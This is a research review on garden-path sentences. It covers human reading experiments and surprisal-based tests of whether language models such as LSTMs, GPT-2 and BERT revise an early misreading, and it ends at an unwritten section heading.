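# Garden-path sentences as a test of whether language models revise early commitments

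## Garden-path sentences and what they showed about human readers

A garden-path sentence is a grammatical sentence whose opening favours a reading that a later word rules out. The name comes from the idiom "to lead someone up the garden path", which means to mislead them. A common example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Most people first take the deer to be the animal the man hunted, but "ran" needs a subject, and the only candidate is "the deer". The correct reading is that the deer ran into the woods while the man was hunting, which leaves open whether he was hunting the deer.

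Psychologists and linguists have studied garden-path sentences since the 1970s. These sentences are useful because the experimenter knows in advance which reading people will start with, which word will overturn it and what they should believe at the end, while ordinary comprehension runs too smoothly to reveal much about how it works. In the late 2010s, researchers began testing the same materials on language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text. At first they mostly wanted to know how much grammar the models had learned. Their interest has since widened because today's models write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, the people who supervise them read that reasoning, and a wrong step near the beginning can shape everything after it. A garden-path sentence is about the smallest example of a wrong step followed by clear evidence against it.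 The measures researchers apply to models, and much of the disagreement over what those measures mean, come from the study of human readers.

In this report, the first reading is the interpretation the opening favours (the man hunted the deer), and the correct reading is the one the whole sentence requires. The disambiguating word, here "ran", rules out the first reading. A control sentence is the garden-path sentence with a comma or an added word that prevents the first reading, as in "While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods". Experimenters need the control because "ran" might be slow to read for other reasons, which would affect both versions equally.

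### Three constructions

Most of the data come from three constructions, each named after its first reading and its correct one. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) illustrates them with a matched set of sentences that all end in the same three words.

| Construction | Garden-path sentence | Control sentence | First reading | Correct reading |
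|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z (noun phrase / zero complement) | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm. | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained relatively calm. | The girl attacked the lamb. | The girl attacked someone or something; the lamb stayed calm. |
| NP/S (noun phrase / sentential complement) | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm. | The girl found that the lamb remained relatively calm. | The girl found the lamb. | The girl found out that the lamb stayed calm. |
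| MV/RR (main verb / reduced relative) | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm. | The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm. | The girl gave the lamb food. | Someone fed the lamb to the girl, and she stayed calm. |

The sentence about the deer is an NP/Z garden path. "Hunted" seems to have a noun phrase as its object but turns out to have no complement, which is the "zero" in the name. In NP/S, the verb's complement is a whole clause, and the reader only has to reinterpret the noun phrase as the subject of that clause instead of the verb's object. In MV/RR, "fed" looks like the main verb but is part of a relative clause that omits "who was". The most famous example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", from a 1970 paper by the psycholinguist Thomas Bever. People slow down least for NP/S, more for NP/Z and most for MV/RR, and any account of the difficulty has to reproduce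 that order.

### One reading at a time

In the classic account, readers follow a single analysis and go back when it fails. Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, argued that two preferences determine which analysis readers follow. Under late closure, readers attach each new word to the phrase or clause already under way if the grammar permits, so they take "the deer" as part of the clause about hunting. Under minimal attachment, they build the structure with the fewest nodes, which are the units in a linguist's tree diagram of a sentence. This explains the NP/S case, since a plain object takes fewer nodes than a clause with its own subject.

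Frazier and Rayner compared this account with two rivals. On the parallel view, readers work out every permissible analysis at the same time. On the minimal-commitment view, they wait to choose until they have read enough to decide. The three accounts predict slower reading in different places. A parallel reader should be slow within the ambiguous phrase, however the sentence ends, because developing several analyses takes effort. A reader who postpones the decision should be slow at the disambiguating words, however the sentence ends, because they do the postponed work there. A reader who has already chosen an analysis should have trouble only with the ending that conflicts with it.

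Sixteen undergraduates read the test sentences while a device tracked their eye movements. A typical item began "Since Jay always jogs a mile". One version continued "this seems like a short distance to him", so "a mile" is the object of "jogs". The other continued "seems like a very short distance to him", so "a mile" is the subject of "seems". The ambiguous phrase was sometimes longer ("a mile and a half").

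With the long phrase, readers took 68 milliseconds per letter when the first reading failed and 50 when it survived. With the short phrase, they took 57 and 55, hardly a difference. The gap was widest on the two words just after the ambiguous phrase, where the long versions took 102 milliseconds per letter against 63. In the long versions that overturned the first reading, the average fixation rose from 236 milliseconds just before those words to 301 as soon as readers reached them. There was no such jump when the first reading survived. On the first pass through the ambiguous phrase, all versions took about the same time, and no longer than the words before it. This is evidence against the simple parallel view, which predicts slower reading in that phrase. Sentences of the NP/S kind showed the same pattern, 56 milliseconds per letter against 47, though the difference narrowly missed significance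 on the strictest test.

This is good evidence that readers favor one analysis before the sentence forces a choice, but weaker evidence that they hold only one. The sample was small, and the two endings put different words after the ambiguous phrase, a flaw that the comma control avoids. Frazier and Rayner also acknowledged that they had tested only the simplest versions of the rival views. A reader who keeps several analyses but ranks them could well have more trouble with one ending than the other.

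The same recordings also give evidence about how readers recover once they notice the problem. The backward eye movements best fitted what Frazier and Rayner called selective reanalysis, in which readers use the nature of the failure to guess where the mistake lies and go straight there. The other two possibilities were that readers reread the sentence from the start, or that they step backwards from the point of failure, undoing one decision after another.

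It also gives a reason why some garden paths are so much worse than others. In "The linguists knew the solution to the problem would not be easy", the words "would not" lack a subject, but the noun phrase directly before them can serve as one, so the reader can easily see how to correct the misreading. In the sentence about the horse, "fell" lacks a subject too, but the reader has already made "the horse" the subject of "raced". That mistake is several words back, and it is hard to spot because "the horse raced past the barn" makes sense on its own.

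"Reanalysis" can mean discarding the old analysis and building a new one from the first word, or it can mean repairing the old one by changing only what the new word contradicts. To repair the analysis of the sentence about the deer, the reader has to detach "the deer" from "hunted", attach it to "ran" as its subject, and then change "hunted" from a verb with an object into a verb without one. Repair is less work than rebuilding, but it adds the risk that the reader will fix the most obvious error and leave the remaining steps undone.

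The longer a reader has held the wrong analysis, the harder it is to repair. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) found that lengthening the ambiguous phrase made recovery harder only when the extra words came after the noun. In the running example, "the brown and furry deer" has little effect on recovery, whereas "the deer that was brown and furry" makes it much harder, because the reader has already taken the deer to be what is hunted and keeps that reading for several more words. A theory of which reading people choose first does not explain which misreadings they can recover from, and results like these led Van Dyke and Lewis (2003) to treat recovery as a separate question.

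### Reweighting in place of repair

The parallel view returned in a stronger form once researchers gave each analysis a probability. In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, Hale (2001) sorted theories by how many analyses a reader carries from word to word. A serial reader carries one. A reader with bounded parallelism carries a few and goes wrong when the correct analysis has dropped out of the set, so some kind of reanalysis has to recover it. A fully parallel reader carries all of them, so "reanalysis plays no role", as Hale put it. Hale instead attributed the difficulty at a word to the total probability of the analyses that the word rules out.

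The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Hale computed a word's surprisal from a grammar whose rules have probabilities. At each point in a sentence, the prefix probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the analyses that fit the words so far. A new word rules out some analyses and lowers this sum. The word's surprisal is the logarithm of the ratio of the old sum to the new one. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each additional bit means that the word was half as probable. The larger the share of the sum that a word eliminates, the higher its surprisal, so a word that rules out the most probable analysis has high surprisal.

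Hale tried this on an MV/RR sentence, "the banker told about the buy-back resigned", with rule probabilities estimated from a sample of newspaper text. The surprisal of "resigned" was 6.7 bits, compared with 5.9 in the control, "the banker who was told about the buy-back resigned". The 0.8-bit difference is in the right direction but small for a construction that gives people so much trouble. Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same quantity in a different way. Levy treated difficulty as the work of shifting resources among competing analyses as evidence comes in, and proved that this measure of how far belief moves is equal to surprisal. The approach became standard in computational work on reading, and in 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave Hale a Test of Time Award for the 2001 paper.

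An invented example shows how such a reader copes with the deer. Suppose that after "While the man hunted the deer" the reader gives probability 0.95 to the reading in which the deer is the object of "hunted" and 0.05 to the reading in which it is the subject of a new clause. Suppose also that "ran" has probability 0.0001 as the next word under the object reading, where it hardly fits, and 0.05 under the subject reading, where many verbs could follow. The overall probability of "ran" is the weighted sum:

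P("ran") = 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002595

surprisal = −log₂ 0.002595 ≈ 8.6 bits

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the new standing of the subject reading:

P(subject reading | "ran") = (0.05 × 0.05) / 0.002595 ≈ 0.96

Suppose that adding the comma raises the probability of the subject reading to 0.99 before the reader reaches "ran". The probability of "ran" is then 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.0001, or about 0.0495, and its surprisal is 4.3 bits. The garden-path effect, meaning the extra surprisal over this control sentence, is also about 4.3 bits. Almost all of it comes from the difference in the probability of the subject reading before "ran", which is 0.05 without the comma and 0.99 with it. A control is always needed because surprisal also depends on how rare the verb is. A verb a hundred times rarer under both readings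 would raise both surprisals by 6.6 bits without changing the effect or the final beliefs.

The reader in this example changed its mind, going from 5 percent to 96 percent for the correct reading, without any repair step. Both analyses were present all along, and the reader only reweighted them. It multiplied each one's probability by how well that analysis had predicted "ran" and then rescaled the results to add up to one.

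Reweighting does not always work so well. Suppose the opening had been more misleading and had lowered the probability of the subject reading to 0.001. The surprisal of "ran" would then be 12.7 bits, much higher than before, but the probability of the subject reading would rise only to about 0.33. The reader would be more surprised and still favor the wrong reading. If the probability had fallen to zero, as it has for a serial reader who is following the other analysis, multiplication could not raise it again, and the reader would have to construct the subject reading anew. So whether a reader can recover by reweighting alone depends on whether the correct reading still has some weight when the evidence arrives. A large surprisal therefore does not by itself show that the reader reached the correct reading.

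Slow reading at "ran" therefore cannot distinguish repair from reweighting, since both predict it. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) notes that surprisal theory describes what readers compute and is officially neutral about the mechanism, even though Hale read it as a claim about full parallelism. One way to investigate further is to test whether the slowdowns are as large as surprisal implies, which requires good estimates of word probabilities and only became possible with better language models. Another is to test what people believe after reading the sentence. The reader in the example ends up giving the object reading a probability of less than 4 percent.

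### What readers still believe afterwards

Until the turn of the century, most researchers assumed that reanalysis either succeeds or fails, and that a reader who gets through the sentence has understood it. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) tested this assumption in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*. Students at Michigan State University read sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", then answered yes or no to questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" and rated their confidence. On the correct reading, the answer is no.

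In the first experiments, the control sentence gave Bill something else to hunt, as in "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods". Among 36 students who read at their own pace, the average "yes" rate was 36.1 percent after garden-path sentences and 13.5 percent after controls. Among another 36, who saw the words flashed one at a time, the rates were higher, at 47.6 and 26.2 percent. People who answered "yes" were about as confident as those who answered "no", so they were probably not guessing. Lengthening the ambiguous phrase to "the deer that was brown and graceful" raised the rate of wrong answers, in line with Ferreira and Henderson. The rate fell when the deer was pacing in a zoo, where hunting is implausible.

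The wrong answers might come from ordinary inference rather than the garden path. If a man is hunting and somebody mentions a deer, it is fair to suppose that he is hunting the deer, whatever the grammar. The pheasant sentence cannot rule this out, because it gives the man something else to hunt. A better control removes the garden path but still allows the inference, for instance by reversing the clauses: "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". When Christianson and colleagues did this, 49.2 percent of answers were still "yes", against 62.1 percent after garden-path sentences. By that measure, most of the wrong answers came from ordinary inference, and the garden path added 13 points.

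To rule out such inferences, the researchers used a small class of reflexive verbs, mostly to do with washing and grooming. "He hunted" leaves open what he hunted, so a reader can infer it, but "Anna dressed" means that Anna dressed herself. A reader who has fully corrected the first reading of "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" therefore has no reason to infer that she dressed the baby. Sixteen students read longer sentences of this type with and without a comma after the first verb. They answered "yes" to questions like "Did Anna dress the baby?" 11.5 percent of the time with the comma and 57.3 percent without it. For ordinary verbs like "hunted", the figures were 41.7 and 71.9 percent. The comma thus reduced "yes" answers by 46 points for reflexive verbs, where inference could not explain them, and by 30 points for ordinary verbs, where it could. Another sixteen students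 read sentences with reflexive verbs in either clause order and gave nearly the same result, 65.6 percent against 12.5 percent.

An effect of that size can be detected with only sixteen people. "Lingering misinterpretation" is now the term for answering questions as if the first reading still held after the sentence has ruled it out.

One of the experiments tests whether these readers reanalysed the sentence at all. Half the time, after a sentence such as "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor", the question was about the main clause: "Did the steak fall to the floor?" Readers got this right about 90 percent of the time, so they had evidently found a subject for "fell". Yet much of the time they also still believed that Harry had chewed the steak. Christianson and colleagues explained this with a theory by the linguists Janet Dean Fodor and Atsu Inoue, who divide the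 repair into two operations. In the first, "steal", the reader takes the noun phrase from the earlier clause to use in the main clause. In the second, "adjust", the reader revises the clause that has lost it. Stealing is practically automatic because "fell" would otherwise have no subject, which English doesn't allow, but adjusting is easy to leave unfinished because "Harry chewed the steak" has no obvious error.

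If the experimenters had asked only about the main clause, or whether the steak was juicy, they would have concluded that people understand garden-path sentences nearly perfectly. Only a question about the initial interpretation reveals the error, and the same is true of any test of a language model.

One explanation is that readers only partly repair their first reading. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) proposed instead that readers build the complete correct structure but fail to remove the old one, so the two compete when the question comes. These explanations differ on whether readers ever fully reach the correct reading, which is hard to tell from yes-or-no answers of this kind. There may also be no single explanation. The manuscript *The type of garden-path matters* presents evidence that the interpretation readers are left with depends on the type of garden path, which is a reason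 to be cautious about generalising from NP/Z sentences.

All of this evidence comes from questions that explicitly mention the first reading, and such questions can revive that reading as well as detect it. Another method avoids them by using structural priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have recently heard or read. If the first reading is still active, people should be more likely to reuse its structure in what they say next, even about something unrelated.

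Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006) tested this idea in three experiments, reported in *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*. Participants read an NP/Z garden path or the same sentence with a comma, then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". The researchers looked at whether participants gave the new verb an object. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, which applies the method to language models, reports that in the first experiment 33.6 percent of completions had an object after the garden path and 29.1 percent after the comma version. The correct reading has a verb without an object in both versions, so it cannot account for the difference. The natural explanation is that the difference comes from the reading people had supposedly given up.

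The difference is only 4.5 points, but it isn't directly comparable to the 46 points for "dressed", because the priming study did not require anyone to hold a false belief about the nurse or the deer. Van Gompel and colleagues took their results as evidence that readers do not fully deactivate the first reading, and they left two explanations open. Readers may not have finished the reanalysis, as Christianson and colleagues thought, or the first reading may have left a trace in memory simply because it had been active. If it left a trace, a reader could answer every question about the deer correctly and still be influenced by the mistake afterwards.

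### How a causal transformer reads

Most current language models are causal transformers, which makes the question of whether traces of an early misreading remain unusually concrete. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a vector at each layer, called a hidden state. It does this using attention, an operation that draws on the states of earlier tokens and gives some more weight than others. "Causal" means that a token's hidden states don't depend on anything after it, so those for "deer" depend only on "While the man hunted the deer". When the network reaches "ran", it computes states for "ran" but doesn't recompute those for "deer", which remain unchanged and available through attention when it processes later tokens.

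Ding explains what this means for garden-path sentences. "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", in which the man did hunt the deer, has the same words as the garden-path sentence up to and including "deer", so the states for "the deer" are identical in the two. They differ in the version with a comma, because the comma comes earlier and can affect them. A human reader who misreads the sentence can look back at the ambiguous phrase and reinterpret it. The transformer can attend back to the phrase, but only to the states it computed on the first encounter, unless the text repeats the words and so gives them new states. The correct reading can therefore form only in the states from "ran" onwards. Ding notes that the architecture alone does not determine whether later text then draws on those states or on the old ones for "the deer".

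Language models have advantages as experimental subjects. At each point the network gives a probability for every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the surprisal of "ran" exactly, without measuring reading times. They can also study the model's hidden states. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the hidden states, such as whether "the deer" is an object or a subject. Another is activation patching, in which researchers replace hidden states with those from another input, such as the version with a comma, and see how the output changes. This shows what the states cause, not just what can be decoded from them.

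For a network, as for a person, there are three separate questions: whether it favoured one reading, whether it adopted the correct one, and whether the first reading stopped influencing it. A model has committed to a reading if that reading dominates what it will do next, and an unusually high surprisal at "ran" compared with the control is a sign of this. Surprisal does not establish that the model adopted the correct reading, as the reader who started from 0.001 showed, and neither does a correct answer about the main clause. The first reading can also persist even when the main clause is understood. Christianson's students mostly knew that the steak had fallen to the floor, but often still believed that Harry had chewed it. Full revision means that the correct reading is in place and the first no longer influences answers about the sentence or the text that comes after it.

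## Surprisal tests on language models

Hale had only a small grammar for computing surprisal. Neural language models let researchers compute it for as many garden-path sentences as they want, so they could rerun the old reading experiments on networks, measuring surprisal instead of reading time.

In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) tested four networks. Three were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a design that predates the transformer. An LSTM processes one word at a time and carries information forward in a state of fixed size. The first LSTM was trained on about 800 million words, the second on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, and the third on one million words. The fourth network, a recurrent neural network grammar, was trained on the same million words as the third LSTM, but with a syntactic tree for each sentence,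 and it builds an explicit syntactic analysis as it processes the words.

One of Futrell and colleagues' NP/Z items was "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". In all four networks, the surprisal of "took off" was higher without a comma after "scratched" than with one. They then replaced "scratched" with "struggled", which cannot take "the vet" as its object. The garden-path effect shrank reliably only in the two LSTMs with the larger training sets. Those two had evidently learned something about which verbs take objects and could still use it after the six words in between.

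Futrell and colleagues tested the main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) ambiguity with sentences such as "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". Leaving out "who was" before "brought" raised the surprisal of "tripped" by 3.6 bits in the Wikipedia LSTM, 2.8 in the grammar network, 1.9 in the LSTM with the most training text and 0.3 in the smallest. An increase of 3.6 bits makes "tripped" about one-twelfth as probable as it is with "who was" included. When "given" replaced "brought", the effect shrank in the three better networks but did not disappear, even though "given" cannot be a main verb. Futrell and colleagues concluded that the networks use the form of the verb only as a noisy cue. Extra surprisal at the disambiguating word can therefore arise even where the grammar rules out the main-verb reading.

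A longer ambiguous phrase makes recovery harder for people, but it did not increase the garden-path effect in any of the four networks that Futrell and colleagues tested. They compared "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew" with a version that puts the extra words before "wrote", which keeps "grew" in the same position. The longer ambiguous phrase reduced the effect in the Wikipedia LSTM and the smallest LSTM, and made no reliable difference in the other two networks. The fixed-size state, in which older information fades, may have something to do with this. A transformer keeps every earlier hidden state, so it may behave differently.

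### From bits to milliseconds

Surprisal and reading time thus both rise at the disambiguating word. The strong form of surprisal theory also predicts how much readers slow down. It holds that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time in a garden-path sentence as in any other, so researchers can measure the added time per bit on ordinary sentences and then check whether the same figure holds for garden-path sentences.

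They start with reading times for ordinary sentences. These usually come from self-paced reading, in which a participant presses a key to reveal each word and hide the one before. A language model provides the surprisal of every word, and a regression estimates how many milliseconds each additional bit adds. The regression also allows for the length, frequency and position of the word, and for the words just before it, because difficulty with one word often slows the next. The researchers then compute the surprisal of the disambiguating word in the garden-path sentence and in the control, and convert the difference into time:

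predicted slowdown = milliseconds per bit × (surprisal in garden path − surprisal in control)

The word is the same in both sentences, so its length and frequency don't affect the comparison. The last step is to compare the prediction with the slowdown in human readers.

Van Schijndel and Linzen (2018), in *Modeling garden path effects without explicit hierarchical syntax*, compared reading times predicted from surprisal with human reading times from two published experiments. To their knowledge, this was the first such comparison using models that cover English broadly. They converted surprisal to reading time at 3.75 milliseconds per bit, a rate taken from earlier work on ordinary reading. Three of their six models used explicit grammars, and the other three were LSTMs.

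| Source of the human data | Construction | Observed slowdown per word | Range of model predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grodner and colleagues (2003) | NP/S | 17 ms | 2–7 ms |
| Grodner and colleagues (2003) | NP/Z | 64 ms | 4–10 ms |
| Sturt and colleagues (1999) | NP/S | 50 ms | 2–8 ms |
| Sturt and colleagues (1999) | NP/Z | 152 ms | 5–10 ms |

Every model predicted a slowdown, and the best LSTM did as well as the best grammar. A few predictions for NP/S came close to the lower end of the uncertainty range around Grodner's figure, but none did for NP/Z. People slowed down three or four times as much for NP/Z as for NP/S, while the models predicted about the same slowdown for both.

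The human figures also vary a great deal between the two experiments. Van Schijndel and Linzen suspected that the display caused this. Grodner's participants saw one word at a time, but Sturt's saw a whole phrase, such as "visited the famous doctor", which probably encouraged them to commit to "the famous doctor" as the object. The size of the models' shortfall therefore depends partly on how the experimenters presented the text, though the models fell short with both displays.

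Using a rate taken from other readers and texts to convert surprisal to reading time is an obvious weakness. A larger study, *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (van Schijndel and Linzen, 2021), estimated the rate from sentences that were not garden paths and added a third construction, the main verb/reduced relative ambiguity (MV/RR). The predicted slowdowns were again far too small. They also seemed to put the three constructions in the wrong order, but the samples were small (73 and 224 participants) and different people had read the different constructions, so the evidence on order was inconclusive.

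### Two thousand readers

For *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,000 people online to build the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark. It covers seven constructions, including NP/S, NP/Z and MV/RR, which have 24 matched sets of sentences each. Every participant read 92 sentences one word at a time and answered a question after each. Forty of the sentences came from a collection of natural texts, so the same people supplied both the garden-path reading times and the data for estimating how much reading time rises with surprisal. No one saw more than four items in any condition, because readers get used to a construction they meet repeatedly. This gave about 8,000 observations per condition and between 220 and 440 per item.

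The surprisal values came from the Wikipedia LSTM that Futrell and colleagues had tested and from the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer with 117 million parameters that OpenAI trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text. According to the study's preprint, *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, each additional bit of GPT-2 surprisal added 1.6 milliseconds to the reading time of the word itself and another 1.6 milliseconds to that of the next word. For the LSTM, the increases were 1.4 and 1.2 milliseconds.

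The slowdown was greatest on the word after the disambiguating word. Readers spent 202 milliseconds longer on that word in MV/RR sentences than in their controls, 150 longer in NP/Z sentences and 64 longer in NP/S sentences. For MV/RR sentences, the LSTM predicted a slowdown of 6.6 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 7.1.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, work through the MV/RR case in round numbers, using totals for the disambiguating word and the two words after it. GPT-2's surprisal over these three words is about 4 bits higher in the garden path than in the control. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, people should take 8 milliseconds longer to read them. They actually take more than 300 milliseconds longer, nearly forty times as much. To predict 300 milliseconds at that rate, the difference would have to be 150 bits, which would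 make the three words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the garden path than in the control. A somewhat better estimate of the probabilities could not close that gap.

A larger slowdown per bit in difficult sentences would not fully explain the mismatch. A rate of 75 milliseconds per bit would fit the MV/RR figure, but it would stretch all the predictions in proportion without correcting their order, which is also wrong. Neither model separated the three constructions, as the uncertainty ranges of its predictions for them overlapped. Zhou and colleagues later gave surprisal a more favourable test on the same benchmark, using a newer network and fitting the regression directly to the garden-path reading times instead of to those for ordinary sentences. The predictions still put MV/RR, the hardest construction for people, level with NP/S, the easiest.

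Huang and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare the difficulty of individual sentences. Among the NP/Z sentences, the slowdown ranged from 59 to 258 milliseconds, and these differences were stable when the researchers split the participants into two random halves. Surprisal generally explained more of the variation between sentences than word length and frequency did, but less than half of what a perfect predictor could have explained in the three constructions. It did much better on the ordinary sentences.

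The benchmark also included sentences with an agreement error, such as "the cards disappears". People slowed down by 57 milliseconds after the error, much less than in NP/Z sentences, even though NP/Z sentences are grammatical. The models underpredicted this slowdown too. These sentences have no correct reading, so the models underpredicted slowdowns even where readers could not revise their analysis to find one.

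### Separating syntax from vocabulary

A word can be improbable because it is rare or because it requires an unlikely structure. Ordinary surprisal, here called lexical surprisal, combines the two. If people give more weight to structure than a language model does, it will underestimate the difficulty of garden paths. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) tested this idea in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* by separating the two sources of improbability.

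They used supertags, which are detailed grammatical labels that specify what a word combines with. In "The squirrels gathered near the tree", the supertag of "gathered" marks a verb that needs only a subject. In "The squirrels gathered a few acorns", it marks a verb that needs an object as well. Arehalli and colleagues trained four LSTMs, identical apart from their random starting points, to predict both the next word and its supertag. A reader who has just seen "gathered" does not yet know which tag is right, so their measure averages over the possible tags:

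syntactic surprisal = −log Σ P(tag | words up to and including this one) × P(tag | words before this one)

The sum runs over all tags. If the network gave a low probability to the tags that fit the word, the sum is small and the syntactic surprisal is high. The word "microbes" after "the newfound" has high lexical surprisal because it is rare, but low syntactic surprisal because a noun was likely there. The word "trying" in "girls trying to save up" has high lexical and syntactic surprisal.

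Arehalli and colleagues then applied the conversion method to the benchmark using lexical surprisal, syntactic surprisal, both, or neither. At the disambiguating word, syntactic surprisal predicted garden-path effects about 3 milliseconds larger than lexical surprisal did for MV/RR, and 1.5 milliseconds larger for each of the other two constructions. Using both measures added less than another millisecond. On the next word, the combination again predicted the largest effects, but syntactic surprisal alone no longer predicted larger effects than lexical surprisal. These results give some support to the idea that language models underweight syntax, but the predictions were still at least an order of magnitude too small when syntax had its own weight.

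Zhou and colleagues point out that the measure covers only the tag of the incoming word, and that a new word cannot change the tags of earlier ones. This limitation matters especially for garden paths. In the sentence about the deer, for example, "ran" requires a change to the tag of "hunted". The measure can also be positive when nothing has changed. If two tags are equally likely both before and after a word, its syntactic surprisal is 1 bit, even though the word gives no information about which tag is right. In Zhou and colleagues' own test, supertag surprisal correctly ranked NP/S as the easiest construction but did not distinguish NP/Z from MV/RR.

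### Larger models

Early results suggested that better models would not solve the problem, even though the networks discussed so far are tiny by present standards. In 2018, Van Schijndel and Linzen trained three LSTMs of increasing size on the same text. The largest was clearly the best at predicting words, but its predictions for NP/S were no closer to the human figure. In the benchmark, GPT-2's prediction for MV/RR was half a millisecond higher than the LSTM's. Timkey and colleagues report that the shortfall has since appeared across a wide range of architectures, training objectives and training texts.

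Earlier work had suggested that the better a model predicts words, the better its surprisal predicts reading times. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that for ordinary reading, this relation reverses with larger transformers. Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, attribute the reversal to large models' superhuman ability to predict rare words, which makes their surprisal low where people read slowly. Huang and colleagues took the finding as a reason to doubt that better word prediction would fix the garden-path results. The finding is only indirect evidence for that doubt, because it comes from natural text with few garden paths.

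Cao and Schuler tested how a model continues a sentence after the disambiguating words, which is closer to a test of revision. They used a different kind of garden path, such as "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill". At first, "that he had arranged to pay" looks like what the householder told the builder. The second "that" shows that this clause identifies the builder as the one he had arranged to pay, and that the message is still to come. A model with the correct reading should continue with something like "was fair". A model that still has the first reading may treat the bill as the thing to be paid and continue with "in two weeks", which leaves the sentence ungrammatical.

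They took 30 such openings and sampled 50 continuations of each from models in five families: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia and Llama-2. An automatic parser judged whether "the bill" had become the subject of a clause, and it was right in 98 of the 100 cases they checked. Larger models produced a smaller share of grammatical continuations.

This result may arise because small models give more weight to the last few words, not because they are better at revising. "That the bill" by itself looks like the start of a clause. Cao and Schuler tested this explanation with openings that have no grammatical continuation, such as "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill". Small models tended to continue as though a new clause had begun, while larger ones more often continued as though "that" were a typing error. If larger models do the same with a real garden path, they keep the first reading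 and discount the evidence against it.

Another experiment tested whether the models chose correctly between "himself" and "herself" at the end of sentences where only one fits the correct reading. Larger models again did worse, but the trend was weak (p < 0.1), and Cao and Schuler thought it might reverse in still larger models. The newest models tested, the Llama-2 family, date from 2023, and the stronger models of 2026 may well behave differently.

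### Models that see the rest of the sentence

Causal language models process text from left to right, but masked models such as BERT learn to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so they always process the disambiguating word together with what follows it. In *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, Baitalik and Datta (2026) compared the two kinds on 100 pairs of garden-path and control sentences, of which 41 were NP/Z, 35 NP/S and 24 MV/RR. They scored the causal models with ordinary surprisal and the masked models with pseudo-surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to each token when only that token is hidden.

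On NP/Z, the average garden-path effect was 6.18 for the causal models and 2.51 for the masked ones. These averages do not show that causal models have more than twice as much trouble, because the first is based on surprisal and the second on pseudo-surprisal, which measure different things. A causal model scores "ran" in the sentence about the deer using only "While the man hunted the deer". A masked model also uses "into the woods", which makes a verb of motion likely however "the deer" is parsed. The models also divide words into tokens differently. Subtracting the control corrects for only part of these differences.

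The averages also rest on few models. Baitalik and Datta checked every model's output for missing values, suspiciously repeated values, tokens misaligned with the words, and scores that changed when several sentences were processed together. Two of the four causal models, both from the Pythia family, failed the check for repeated values. This suggests a fault in the scoring, so their results can't be used to judge how Pythia handles garden paths. The remaining causal models were GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, two sizes of one model from 2019, with effects of 5.86 and 6.50. All three masked models passed, but their effects ranged from 4.33 for RoBERTa and 3.33 for BERT to −0.15 for DeBERTa, which is indistinguishable from zero. The comparison therefore shows that a model that sees the rest of the sentence can have a small effect, but it doesn't establish a general difference between causal and masked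 models.

Within the GPT-2 models, where the scores are comparable, the effect was much larger for NP/Z than for MV/RR, whereas people show the opposite order. Baitalik and Datta had no human reading times for their sentences, but the pattern matches the misranking in the benchmark.

### What a small effect leaves open

A small garden-path effect can arise even if the model did not keep both readings open. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that "ran" has probability 0.05 under the subject reading, in which the deer runs, and that its surprisal in the control sentence is 4.3 bits. Now take two invented models that have just processed "While the man hunted the deer".

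The first model has not committed to either reading and gives each a probability of 0.5. Under the object reading, it gives "ran" a probability of only 0.0001. The overall probability of "ran" is about 0.025, so its surprisal is 5.3 bits, and the garden-path effect is 1 bit. After reading "ran", the model gives the subject reading a probability above 0.99.

The second model has committed to the object reading, giving it a probability of 0.95. But it was trained on text full of missing commas and dropped words, so under that reading it still gives "ran" a probability of 0.024. The overall probability is again about 0.025 (0.95 × 0.024 + 0.05 × 0.05), and the effect is again 1 bit. After "ran", though, this model gives the subject reading only 10 percent. It still favors the reading in which the man hunts the deer, with "ran" treated as an error in the text.

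Researchers could distinguish these two models by asking them what the man hunted or by examining their hidden states, but not by measuring surprisal at "ran".

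## Why language models are less surprised than people

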